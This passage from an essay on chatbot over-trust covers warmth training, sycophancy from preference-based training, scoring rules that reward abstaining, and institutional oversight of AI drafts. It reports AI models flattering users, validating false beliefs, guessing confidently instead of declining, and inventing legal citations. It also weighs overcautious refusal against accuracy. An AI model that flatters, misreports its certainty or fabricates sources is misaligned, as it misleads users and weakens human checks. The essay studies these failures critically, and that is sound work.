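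Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a reason to trust it less. Participants rated the neutral version 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm version 5.7. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one, and can't show what effect a cold one would have.

Training a model to be warm can also make its answers less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write more warmly and compared each with its original version. The July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions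 for making a reply warmer. The warmer reply had to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail the same.

Even so, the warm models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. In the institute's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. They also describe these models as "up to 30% less accurate", which isn't quite the same as 30 percentage points. If a model that was right 90% of the time loses 30 points, it is right 60% of the time, a fall of a third.

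According to The Decoder, the gap between warm and original models nearly doubled to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, which implies an ordinary gap of six or seven. The gap was about five points when users expressed admiration, and it grew when they included a mistaken belief in the question. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a provider that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

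Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and her colleagues also trained some models to be colder. These models performed as well as before or better, according to the project's web page, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Warmth itself therefore seems to have made the warm models perform worse. A plausible explanation is that people who comfort one another in writing also tend to agree with one another, so a model that learns to comfort people also learns to agree with them.

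All five models are now old, and a provider that checks accuracy while adjusting a chatbot's personality may avoid much of the damage. The experiment shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't give the error rate of any product on sale in 2026.

The two effects of warmth, lower accuracy and greater acceptance, multiply. Suppose a neutral chatbot is right 90 times in 100, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. They then accept 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Now suppose warm training lowers its accuracy to 83 in 100 and its manner doubles the odds of acceptance. People then accept about 89% of its right answers and 67% of its wrong ones, which gives them 74 right answers and 11 wrong ones, or two more right and six more wrong than with the neutral chatbot.

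### Dennett's proposals, and the case for a kind machine

Dennett warned against giving clueless machines too much authority. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he called human-like touches "false advertising" and wanted to hold anyone who encourages too much trust in an AI system morally and legally accountable. He proposed making companies disclose the kinds of question their systems can't responsibly answer, much as American drug advertisements list side effects.

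Dennett also suggested reversing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person and the machine passes if it fools her. His version would test the judge, who would need to find the system's weaknesses before being licensed to operate it. He expected that even skilled operators would sometimes give in and "befriend" their tools.

In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, quoted in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024), Dennett urged people to "expose and ridicule all gratuitous anthropomorphism" and wanted the makers of systems that impersonate people sent to prison. In a later essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called for a ban on creating "counterfeit people".

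A ban on chatbots impersonating humans would protect people who don't know they are talking to a machine, but it would do much less for those who know and still trust it too much. Weizenbaum's secretary took ELIZA seriously even though she had watched him write it. In the experiment with 2,800 people and a flattering chatbot, a notice that it wasn't human didn't reduce its influence. Licensing users makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic system, but no one could examine everybody who asks a chatbot for medical advice.

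The most useful of his ideas is that a chatbot should disclose its weaknesses, provided it does so in the answers they affect. Few people would read a list of two hundred questions that a chatbot is unsuited to answer, but a tenant asking about a deposit would notice a reply that began, "I often get deposit deadlines wrong unless I know the city."

Dennett gave less weight to how a friendly manner can help people. Gulati and Oliver point out that a text chat has no face or gaze, so users feel less judged and disclose more. They regard this as another way chatbots gain unearned trust. But it also means a man too ashamed of a symptom to tell his doctor may describe it to a chatbot, when he would otherwise have asked nobody.

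A less accurate chatbot can do more good if more people are willing to use it. Suppose 100 people have such a symptom, and 40 of them would ask a curt chatbot that is right 90% of the time, while 60 would ask a kind one that is right 83% of the time. The curt chatbot gives 36 people a right answer and 4 a wrong one, while the kind one gives about 50 a right answer and 10 a wrong one. The kind chatbot is better if a wrong answer does little harm, but worse if a wrong answer leads someone with a tumour to put off seeing a doctor for a year. Comfort also has value, since a widower who can't sleep may want company more than information.

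Providers may not have to choose between warmth and accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, the warm chatbot rewrote an already complete answer, so it gave the same facts as the neutral one. A product could likewise settle the facts before adjusting the tone. This wouldn't remove the extra agreement that a warm tone brings, so the target of the warmth also matters. "I'm sorry, that must have been frightening" consoles the user without endorsing anything, whereas "You're right to trust your instincts" endorses a claim that may be false.

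### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can arise without anyone wanting it, because of how developers turn people's opinions into training:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A person, sometimes an ordinary user, picks the one she prefers.
3. Developers train a preference model on many such choices, so that it can predict which reply people will like.
4. They adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher on the preference model.

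The person in step 2 judges the reply within a minute or so of reading it, usually long before anyone could discover that a pleasing answer was wrong.

A slight preference for agreement at step 2 can become a strong habit by step 4. A common kind of preference model gives each reply a score so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose that when a user is mistaken, people prefer the reply that agrees with him 60% of the time. The agreeable reply then scores about 0.4 higher. In one standard method, training changes the model's odds of writing A rather than B as follows:

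new odds = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ β)

Here β is a number that developers choose, and a small β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before training and β is 0.1, the odds after training are about 57 to 1 in favour of agreeing. The chatbot then agrees with mistaken users 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters wanted it to correct them. These figures are invented, and real training includes other rewards that can limit this habit. But *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023) found that people and preference models both sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

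On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT praise poor ideas and encourage users' anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

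Chatbots' flattery also affects how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel of their own, those who received flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace.

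The same people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If their ratings had been used in step 2, they would have trained the next model to flatter more. This fits the finding that users gave more thumbs-up to conversations with a high potential for disempowerment. Cheng and her colleagues measured people's intentions right after the conversation, so nobody knows how many of the quarrels lasted longer as a result.

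Providers can reduce sycophancy when they look for it. In 2026, Anthropic changed Claude's training and halved its rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. The earlier rate was 25%, so halving it would still leave sycophancy in about one in eight of these conversations. Anthropic used its own definition and did its own counting, so its rates can't be compared with another company's.

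### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can teach a model to guess in much the same way as it teaches flattery. Kalai and his colleagues explained why a model that always guesses does well on ordinary tests. They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would help while all the others reward guessing, so they propose changing the scoring of the main tests and stating the scoring rule in the question.

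The rule uses a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is c can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering. This is more than zero when c × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − c) × t, which simplifies to c > t. The model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

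If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or three points, while a right answer earns one and declining earns none. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. Ordinary tests in effect set t at zero, so any guess is worth making.

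The scoring method can reverse a ranking. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The last three columns give the score per 100 questions, calculated from those results under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | One point (t = 0.5) | Three points (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
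| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini beats the newer model by two points on an ordinary leaderboard, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. Neither was told of any penalty, so this doesn't show how they would behave if they knew about one.

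A model can also answer many questions correctly and still guess at the rest. In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place by answering 53% of the questions correctly. On 88% of the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Newer models have since replaced it, and their rates will differ, but a provider can't assume that a model that answers more questions correctly will be more likely to decline the others.

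Too much caution also does harm. Suppose a chatbot is 99% sure of 60 answers and 80% sure of another 40, and its confidence matches its accuracy. If it answers only when it is at least 90% sure, it declines the 40, which prevents 8 wrong answers but also withholds 32 right ones. Users can sometimes find those 32 elsewhere, but they may not bother.

The sensible threshold, t, depends on the question. If a right answer about the deposit saves the tenant $10 worth of searching and a wrong one costs her $500, the loss is fifty times the gain, so t should be 50 ÷ 51, or about 98%. For a film recommendation, t could be close to zero. A provider seldom knows the stakes, so it is often better for the chatbot to say what information is missing than to refuse outright. "That depends on your city, and it's usually between two and six weeks" gives the tenant more information than "thirty days" or "I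 don't know".

### Asking before answering

A chatbot that asks the tenant where she lives can give her the right deadline, but the question may also make her less careful with the chatbot's answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this on 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements. The assistant either answered at once or first asked two questions about the person's preferences and then followed them. Two of its three plans broke one of the requirements. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock herself within a week was offered one that would take two weeks to arrive.

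The last row of the table does not come from the paper. It uses d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| d′ | 0.6 | 0.7 |

People who had answered questions accepted more plans, both sound and faulty, and they could tell the two apart about as well as before. Some of the extra acceptance was justified because the plans now suited them better, and they asked for fewer changes to suit their taste. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant didn't rise, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the change.

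People were most careless about the points the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with a fault there, compared with 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere. After discussing who would install the lock, they seem to have regarded installation as settled. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system should check its work most carefully on those points, since users are likely to check them least. The reply could also set each requirement beside the plan, so that "needed within a week" appears next to "arrives in two weeks".

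Asking questions can still be worthwhile despite these results, because the researchers planted the same number of faults in both groups, whereas a real question may prevent some. If people accept 52% of faulty answers after questions and 39% without them, asking reduces the number accepted as long as it prevents more than a quarter of the faults. Asking the tenant for her city would surely do so, since the missing city was the whole problem, but asking whether she prefers a formal or a friendly letter might not.

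The participants had nothing to lose from a bad plan, and anyone could have spotted the faults by rereading the requirements. Factual errors are probably harder to spot. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error.

### When someone asks "Should I leave my husband?"

A provider can train a chatbot to help with a decision without taking it over. The chatbot should ask about what it can't know, give considerations before any recommendation, suggest several things the user could say instead of one script, and name a person who could help. No experiment has shown that this approach as a whole leads people to better decisions, so the case for it rests mainly on argument.

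Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband has hardly spoken to her since he lost his job and that they argued again last night, and asks whether she should leave him. A bad reply would say that he is emotionally unavailable, that she deserves better and that she should leave, and would include a message for her to send him tonight. The chatbot would have judged the marriage and decided what she should say to her husband after hearing only her side of one argument, but she may still find the reply kind and perceptive.

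Another bad reply tells her that only she can decide and that she might consider therapy. This leaves the decision to her but doesn't help her make it.

In a good reply, the chatbot would first ask whether the user ever feels afraid of her husband, because the rest of the reply depends on the answer. It would point out that it has heard only her account, and that a man who goes silent after losing his job may be depressed, ashamed or getting ready to leave the marriage. It could ask whether things were good before, whether he knows how close she is to leaving, and what would have to change for her to want to stay. It could offer to explain the facts of how a separation would affect her housing and money. If she wanted to write to him, it could draft one message asking for a talk and another asking for time apart, so she could see which is closer to what she means. It might also ask whether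 she could talk to a friend who knows them both.

All of that at once would be far too much, so the chatbot should ask a question or two and wait.

An obvious objection is that this is evasive and paternalistic. The woman is an adult who asked a direct question, and a friend would tell her what he thought. A chatbot that claims to respect her but keeps asking her what she thinks is withholding its help.

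The objection holds for some replies. If she writes that her husband has hit her, the chatbot should tell her plainly that this is dangerous and how to reach help, without first listing considerations on both sides. If she asks how long a divorce takes where she lives, it should answer. If she has heard the considerations and still wants its opinion, it can give one, along with its reasons and any fact that would change it, so that she can argue with it. For example, it might say that, from what she has described, it would try an honest conversation before leaving, unless she has already tried that and he refused. Refusing to give any view would be paternalistic, since it assumes that she can't hear an opinion without obeying it.

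Developers can't easily train for the difference. The study of Claude found that a respectful phrase can sway an automatic grader even when the advice is the same. A better test, though much slower than collecting a thumbs-up, would be whether users can afterwards explain their decision in their own words and whether they still endorse it a month later.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

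Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises from time to time. The two documents give mostly the same guidance on over-trust.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acceptable where the person "would endorse" it "on reflection" | The assistant should support users' ties to other people and avoid fostering isolation or emotional reliance |
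| Autonomy | Claude should encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views | The assistant should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own |
| Uncertainty | Claude's confidence should match the evidence, and it should admit what it doesn't know | A confident right answer is best, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer |
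| Flattery | Claude should not flatter, or be "dishonestly diplomatic" | The assistant should "not flatter them or agree with them all the time" |

Anthropic's standard for reliance on Claude is what the user would want on reflection, which allows for people who simply want a job done. Someone who asks for code may have no wish to learn programming, whereas someone who depends on Claude for comfort might on reflection want other support too. The standard is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires guessing what a stranger would want. Anthropic also gives a reason for caution that no human adviser has. Claude talks to so many people that even a slight push towards its own opinions could make a society's views more alike.

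OpenAI's ranking of answers fits well with the scoring rule, since it puts giving no answer above giving a wrong one. But it gives only an order, so someone has to decide how much worse a confident mistake is than no answer before developers can turn the ranking into a test. The mistake may be fifty times worse if the question is about a deposit, but hardly worse if it is about a film.

These statements describe what the companies want, and a model may behave otherwise. The Model Spec warned against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o. Anthropic found sycophantic replies in a quarter of relationship conversations from the months just after it published the constitution. Both companies made progress once they measured the behaviour and changed the training.

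An outsider can test some of the aims. She can test for flattery by describing the same quarrel once as the wife and once as the husband, and checking whether the chatbot sides with whoever is typing. She can test honesty about uncertainty by leaving out a decisive fact, such as the tenant's city, and counting how often the chatbot asks for it. The aims for reliance are much harder to test from outside, because dependence develops over weeks and only the provider can see who keeps coming back.

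### What a provider gains from trust

Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople and think users should expect a conflict of interest. A good salesperson, they say, listens, adapts to the customer and makes her feel understood, and a chatbot can imitate all of this while serving the company's goals, such as more use or more data. They add that honesty might reduce users' trust in a company, since a chatbot that disclosed its limitations and error rates would seem less competent. They want companies to disclose their commercial aims so that users know which goals a chatbot serves.

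Gulati and Oliver cite OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT as evidence that the conflict is growing. When it announced the plans in January 2026, OpenAI promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Even if it keeps that promise, it will earn more from advertising when people spend longer in the chat. Gulati and Oliver argue for the comparison with salespeople but don't offer an experiment showing that any chatbot puts sales ahead of its users' interests.

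Providers can also make money by deserving their customers' trust. A law firm that finds invented cases in its filings will change suppliers, and a software company notices within hours when a model's code doesn't run. Such customers pay well and test what they buy. A provider that tells them when its model is unsure saves them from having to check everything. Flattery can also harm a provider's business. OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering update that millions of people were using.

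How well this protects users depends on how often they discover the mistakes. Suppose a provider makes its chatbot more agreeable, and each month 100 extra users stay as a result but 300 others receive bad advice. If everyone who is badly advised finds out and leaves, the provider ends up with 200 fewer users. If only one in ten finds out and leaves, it ends up with 70 more. Programmers usually find out, but someone whose chatbot wrongly told her that her husband was a narcissist may never do so, and she may keep recommending the chatbot to her friends.

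Providers therefore have the strongest incentive to let chatbots flatter customers in conversations about relationships, health and faith, where customers are least able to judge the quality of the answers. Published tests can change this incentive because they let people compare chatbots on qualities they couldn't have noticed for themselves. Providers have a reason to publish the results when their models do well, and to keep using satisfaction scores when their models do badly.

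## Setting rules for chatbot use in institutions

Published tests can help a hospital or a court choose a chatbot, but they don't show what the nurses or clerks there will do with its answers, so managers have to find that out themselves.

Suppose a city housing office rules on disputes about deposits, and its staff want a chatbot to answer tenants' questions, summarise files and draft rulings. The office could take seven steps:

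1. List every use, and assign each a level of authority.
2. Test staff and chatbot together on the office's own past cases.
3. Name who answers for each kind of result.
4. Give reviewers the time, information and power to say no.
5. Plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch.
6. Have staff do some of the work without the chatbot.
7. Let people affected by a decision appeal to a person.

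No one has tested all these steps together. A large experiment supports joint testing, but the case for appeals rests mostly on argument.

### Listing the uses

The list should include anything staff already do without permission, such as pasting a tenant's file into a chatbot on their own phones. The office can then place each use on the ladder of authority. It might let the chatbot answer questions about opening hours by itself and draft letters for a clerk to read, but give it no part in deciding whether a landlord acted in bad faith.

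In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green suggests sorting decisions by how much they depend on individual circumstances and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous tests. This table applies his scheme to the housing office.

| | Calculating interest on a late deposit | Deciding whether illness excuses a late claim |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot has passed rigorous tests | The chatbot does most of the work | A person decides, with the chatbot's help only if tests show that it improves decisions |
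| It hasn't | A person does the work, with the same condition on help | A person decides alone |

Green would first ask whether the government should use an algorithm at all. He wants to ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the technology becomes. People who disagree with him about the police can still ask the same question. If an office would never want a chatbot to judge a tenant's honesty, it can rule out that use before spending money on tests.

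### Testing staff and chatbot together

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) shows why it isn't enough to test the chatbot alone. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in the UK each imagined being the patient in one or two of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants then named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

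Given the full scenario directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing the right action than people without a chatbot, and they were worse at identifying a relevant condition, since people without a chatbot had 1.76 times their odds of doing so.

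Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. A relevant condition came up in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, and even when one did, people often left it out of their final answers. Small differences in wording also changed the models' responses unpredictably. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

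Only some of these failures are over-trust. People who dropped a correct suggestion relied on the model too little, and those who left out a symptom made the same mistake as the tenant who didn't name her city. Medical exam questions did not predict these failures, and tests in which another language model played the patient also missed them, because the simulated patients got better results than real people did.

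All three models are now old. In a more recent study, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than doctors advised in 52% of emergencies, and more urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on the cases in between. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect typical use, because people are supposed to add context by answering follow-up questions.

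That objection is fair for a test with single answers, but Bean and colleagues let participants send as many messages as they liked, and the participants still did worse than the models alone. Other leading chatbots have done better in 2026, recognising nearly every psychiatric emergency as urgent when given enough clinical detail, although they recommended overly urgent care for many milder cases. Those tests used prepared messages too, so they can't show whether newer models have closed the gap that Bean and colleagues found. John Mafi, a UCLA Health doctor quoted by Advisory Board, wants controlled trials of such products before release.

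The housing office can run a smaller trial on closed cases for which senior staff have agreed the correct outcome. Some clerks work alone, others use the chatbot, and the chatbot also answers by itself. Some files should lack an important fact, as tenants' letters often do. Suppose clerks alone get 85% right, the chatbot alone 92%, and clerks with the chatbot 88%. The chatbot seems to help the clerks, but they are rejecting some of its correct answers or adding their own mistakes. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and other doctors using AI also did worse than the AI alone.

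With 200 answers in each group, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The office would need about 2,000 per group to detect a difference that small reliably. A small office can't collect that many, but it could share a test with other cities, and 200 cases are enough to reveal a severe problem.

### Who answers for a mistake

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled this out, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It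 rejected the argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. This makes checking the responsibility of the party that can do it with the least effort. Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot once, whereas thousands of customers would each have had to open the link. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot predated ChatGPT, but an office that puts a chatbot on its website should expect to be held responsible for the chatbot's statements.

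A firm can also be responsible for a report that a chatbot helped to write. In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report costing about A$440,000 to an Australian government department. The report, on a system for penalising jobseekers, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught these errors before the report was published. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed them afterwards. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed, but a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

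Naming one responsible person can create a scapegoat. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The housing office should therefore name at least two people. The clerk is responsible for reading the draft and the file. The manager who approved the chatbot is responsible for whether it suits the job and whether the clerk has time to read both documents.

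### Why a human in the loop can be a formality

People who design such systems often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the machine's output before it takes effect. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, Steven Schwartz represented a man suing an airline over a knee injury. He used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. When he asked whether one of them was real, it answered that it was. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca was the human in the loop, but his signature added no protection because he hadn't checked the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

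Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill AI (2026) reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

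The count roughly tripled in less than ten months, but some of that growth may come from people looking harder and reporting older cases. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. It also includes only what judges catch and write about, as National Magazine points out about a similar Canadian count.

Many of the database's recent entries concern people without a lawyer, who may not know how to look up a case, but others concern professionals whose job includes checking cases. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent sources. In May, Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order; the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI.

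Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* notes that such filings persist despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. Buying a specialist tool isn't enough either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false content in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools. Those tools have changed since, but Charlotin's database still lists products from major legal publishers among the causes. UNC Law Library also describes a 2026 court rule that explicitly requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, which LoDuca didn't do.

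In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at supervising machines. She pointed out that designers install a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it does the job well. They automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks. People can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Operators of reliable machines also get little practice, so Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

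Green applies this to government. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed the discretion of the person deciding, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that none of the three approaches works reliably:

- An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without thinking.
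- People with discretion often use it badly. American judges have frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and have treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score.
- The policies that ask for meaningful oversight don't define it. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it too much, but explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias survives training.

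He adds that such policies also do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. If officials don't trust an algorithm without someone to correct it, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency should have to publish evidence that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then get approval from the public or an elected body.

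Green's evidence is strong for predictions such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, because a reviewer has no quick way to tell a good prediction from a bad one. It is less convincing for chatbots in general. He writes that judging a prediction is harder than making one, but checking a citation is much easier than writing a brief, and LoDuca could have looked up the cases in a few minutes. Green also mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's advice can help. Human review is therefore most likely to work when the reviewer has a quick, independent way to check the output and uses it.

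### How many errors get through

Suppose the housing office's chatbot writes 1,000 drafts, and a clerk spends two minutes reviewing each. At first, 2% of the drafts contain errors, and clerks catch half of them. A better model then reduces the error rate to 0.5%, but clerks have grown used to good drafts and catch one error in ten.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 drafts | 20 | 5 |
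| Errors caught | 10 | 0.5 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 4.5 |
| Hours of review per error caught | 3.3 | 67 |

Tenants are better off with the newer model, since fewer than half as many errors reach them. But the clerks' checks now add almost nothing, and the office has lost its way of noticing problems. Because clerks catch only a tenth of the errors, the office records just one in every 2,000 drafts, and the manager may believe that the chatbot makes a tenth as many errors as it does. If an update then raises the error rate to 5% and clerks still catch only a tenth, 45 errors in every 1,000 drafts will get through.

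Review can add more errors than it removes. If clerks wrongly change one correct draft in a hundred, they add about ten errors to every 1,000 drafts from the better model and remove, on average, half an error. At $30 an hour, reviewing 1,000 drafts costs about $1,000. That is $100 for each error caught with the older model, which is reasonable if a wrong ruling does $500 of damage, but $2,000 for each error caught with the better model.

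The office could stop reviewing drafts and accept five errors instead of 4.5. It would usually do better to spend the same 33 hours on the 100 riskiest drafts, such as those with unusual leases or missing documents. Clerks would then have 20 minutes for each. If those drafts contain four of the five errors and clerks catch 60% of those four with the extra time, about 2.6 errors get through in total. A clerk should also read a small random sample of the other drafts, in case the office is wrong about which ones are risky.

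Reviewers need information as well as time. The screen should show the tenant's documents and the text of the statute next to the draft, because a clerk who sees only the draft can judge little except its style. Rejecting a draft shouldn't take more effort than approving it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff may overrule an algorithm. This requirement may prevent bad corrections, but it will also discourage good ones.

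Requiring reviewers to reject a fixed share of drafts would not solve the problem. Green describes guidance from European and British regulators that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the machine too often. If the older model gets 20 drafts in 1,000 wrong, an ideal reviewer would reject only those 20. If she had to reject 100, at least 80 of them would be sound.

Institutions can plant errors in chatbot drafts to measure how many errors reviewers catch, without pushing them to disagree with the chatbot. If an office includes 20 deliberately wrong drafts in every 1,000 and its clerks catch half of such errors on average, they will nearly always find between 6 and 14 of the 20, so finding only two would show that their attention has dropped sharply. The planted errors have to resemble the chatbot's real ones, because a clerk who spots every misspelled name may still miss a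 wrong deadline.

Planting errors might also help keep clerks alert, because they would face 25 wrong drafts in every 1,000 instead of five. Managers should respond to poor results by changing the workload or the screen before blaming a clerk. If managers punish clerks for each missed error, a clerk's safest course is to reject anything doubtful, and tenants with good claims will wait longer.

### Keeping some work unaided

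Doctors in Poland may have lost some of their skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the study covered September 2021 to March 2022 and included 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

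Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

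The Decoder notes that the study was observational and involved a single AI system. The patients or the workload may have changed at the same time. Even when doctors used the software, the detection rate after the change was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. Since such software usually helps doctors find more adenomas, something other than lost skill may have lowered both figures. The software also wasn't a chatbot, and the study followed the doctors for only a few months. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling, but it is weak evidence of how much to expect.

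Experts have responded by calling for regular practice without AI. If the software helps doctors find an adenoma in three more patients per hundred, then examining real patients without it for practice would leave three more per hundred with an unnoticed adenoma. Doctors could avoid this by practicing on recordings of past examinations, if that maintains the same skill.

The housing office has an easier task. Its clerks could decide one closed case in twenty without the chatbot and compare their decisions with the agreed outcomes. If their decisions matched less often over time, the manager could take this as a warning that the clerks were becoming less able to judge the chatbot's drafts. The practice would also help the clerks when the chatbot is out of service.

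### Appeals

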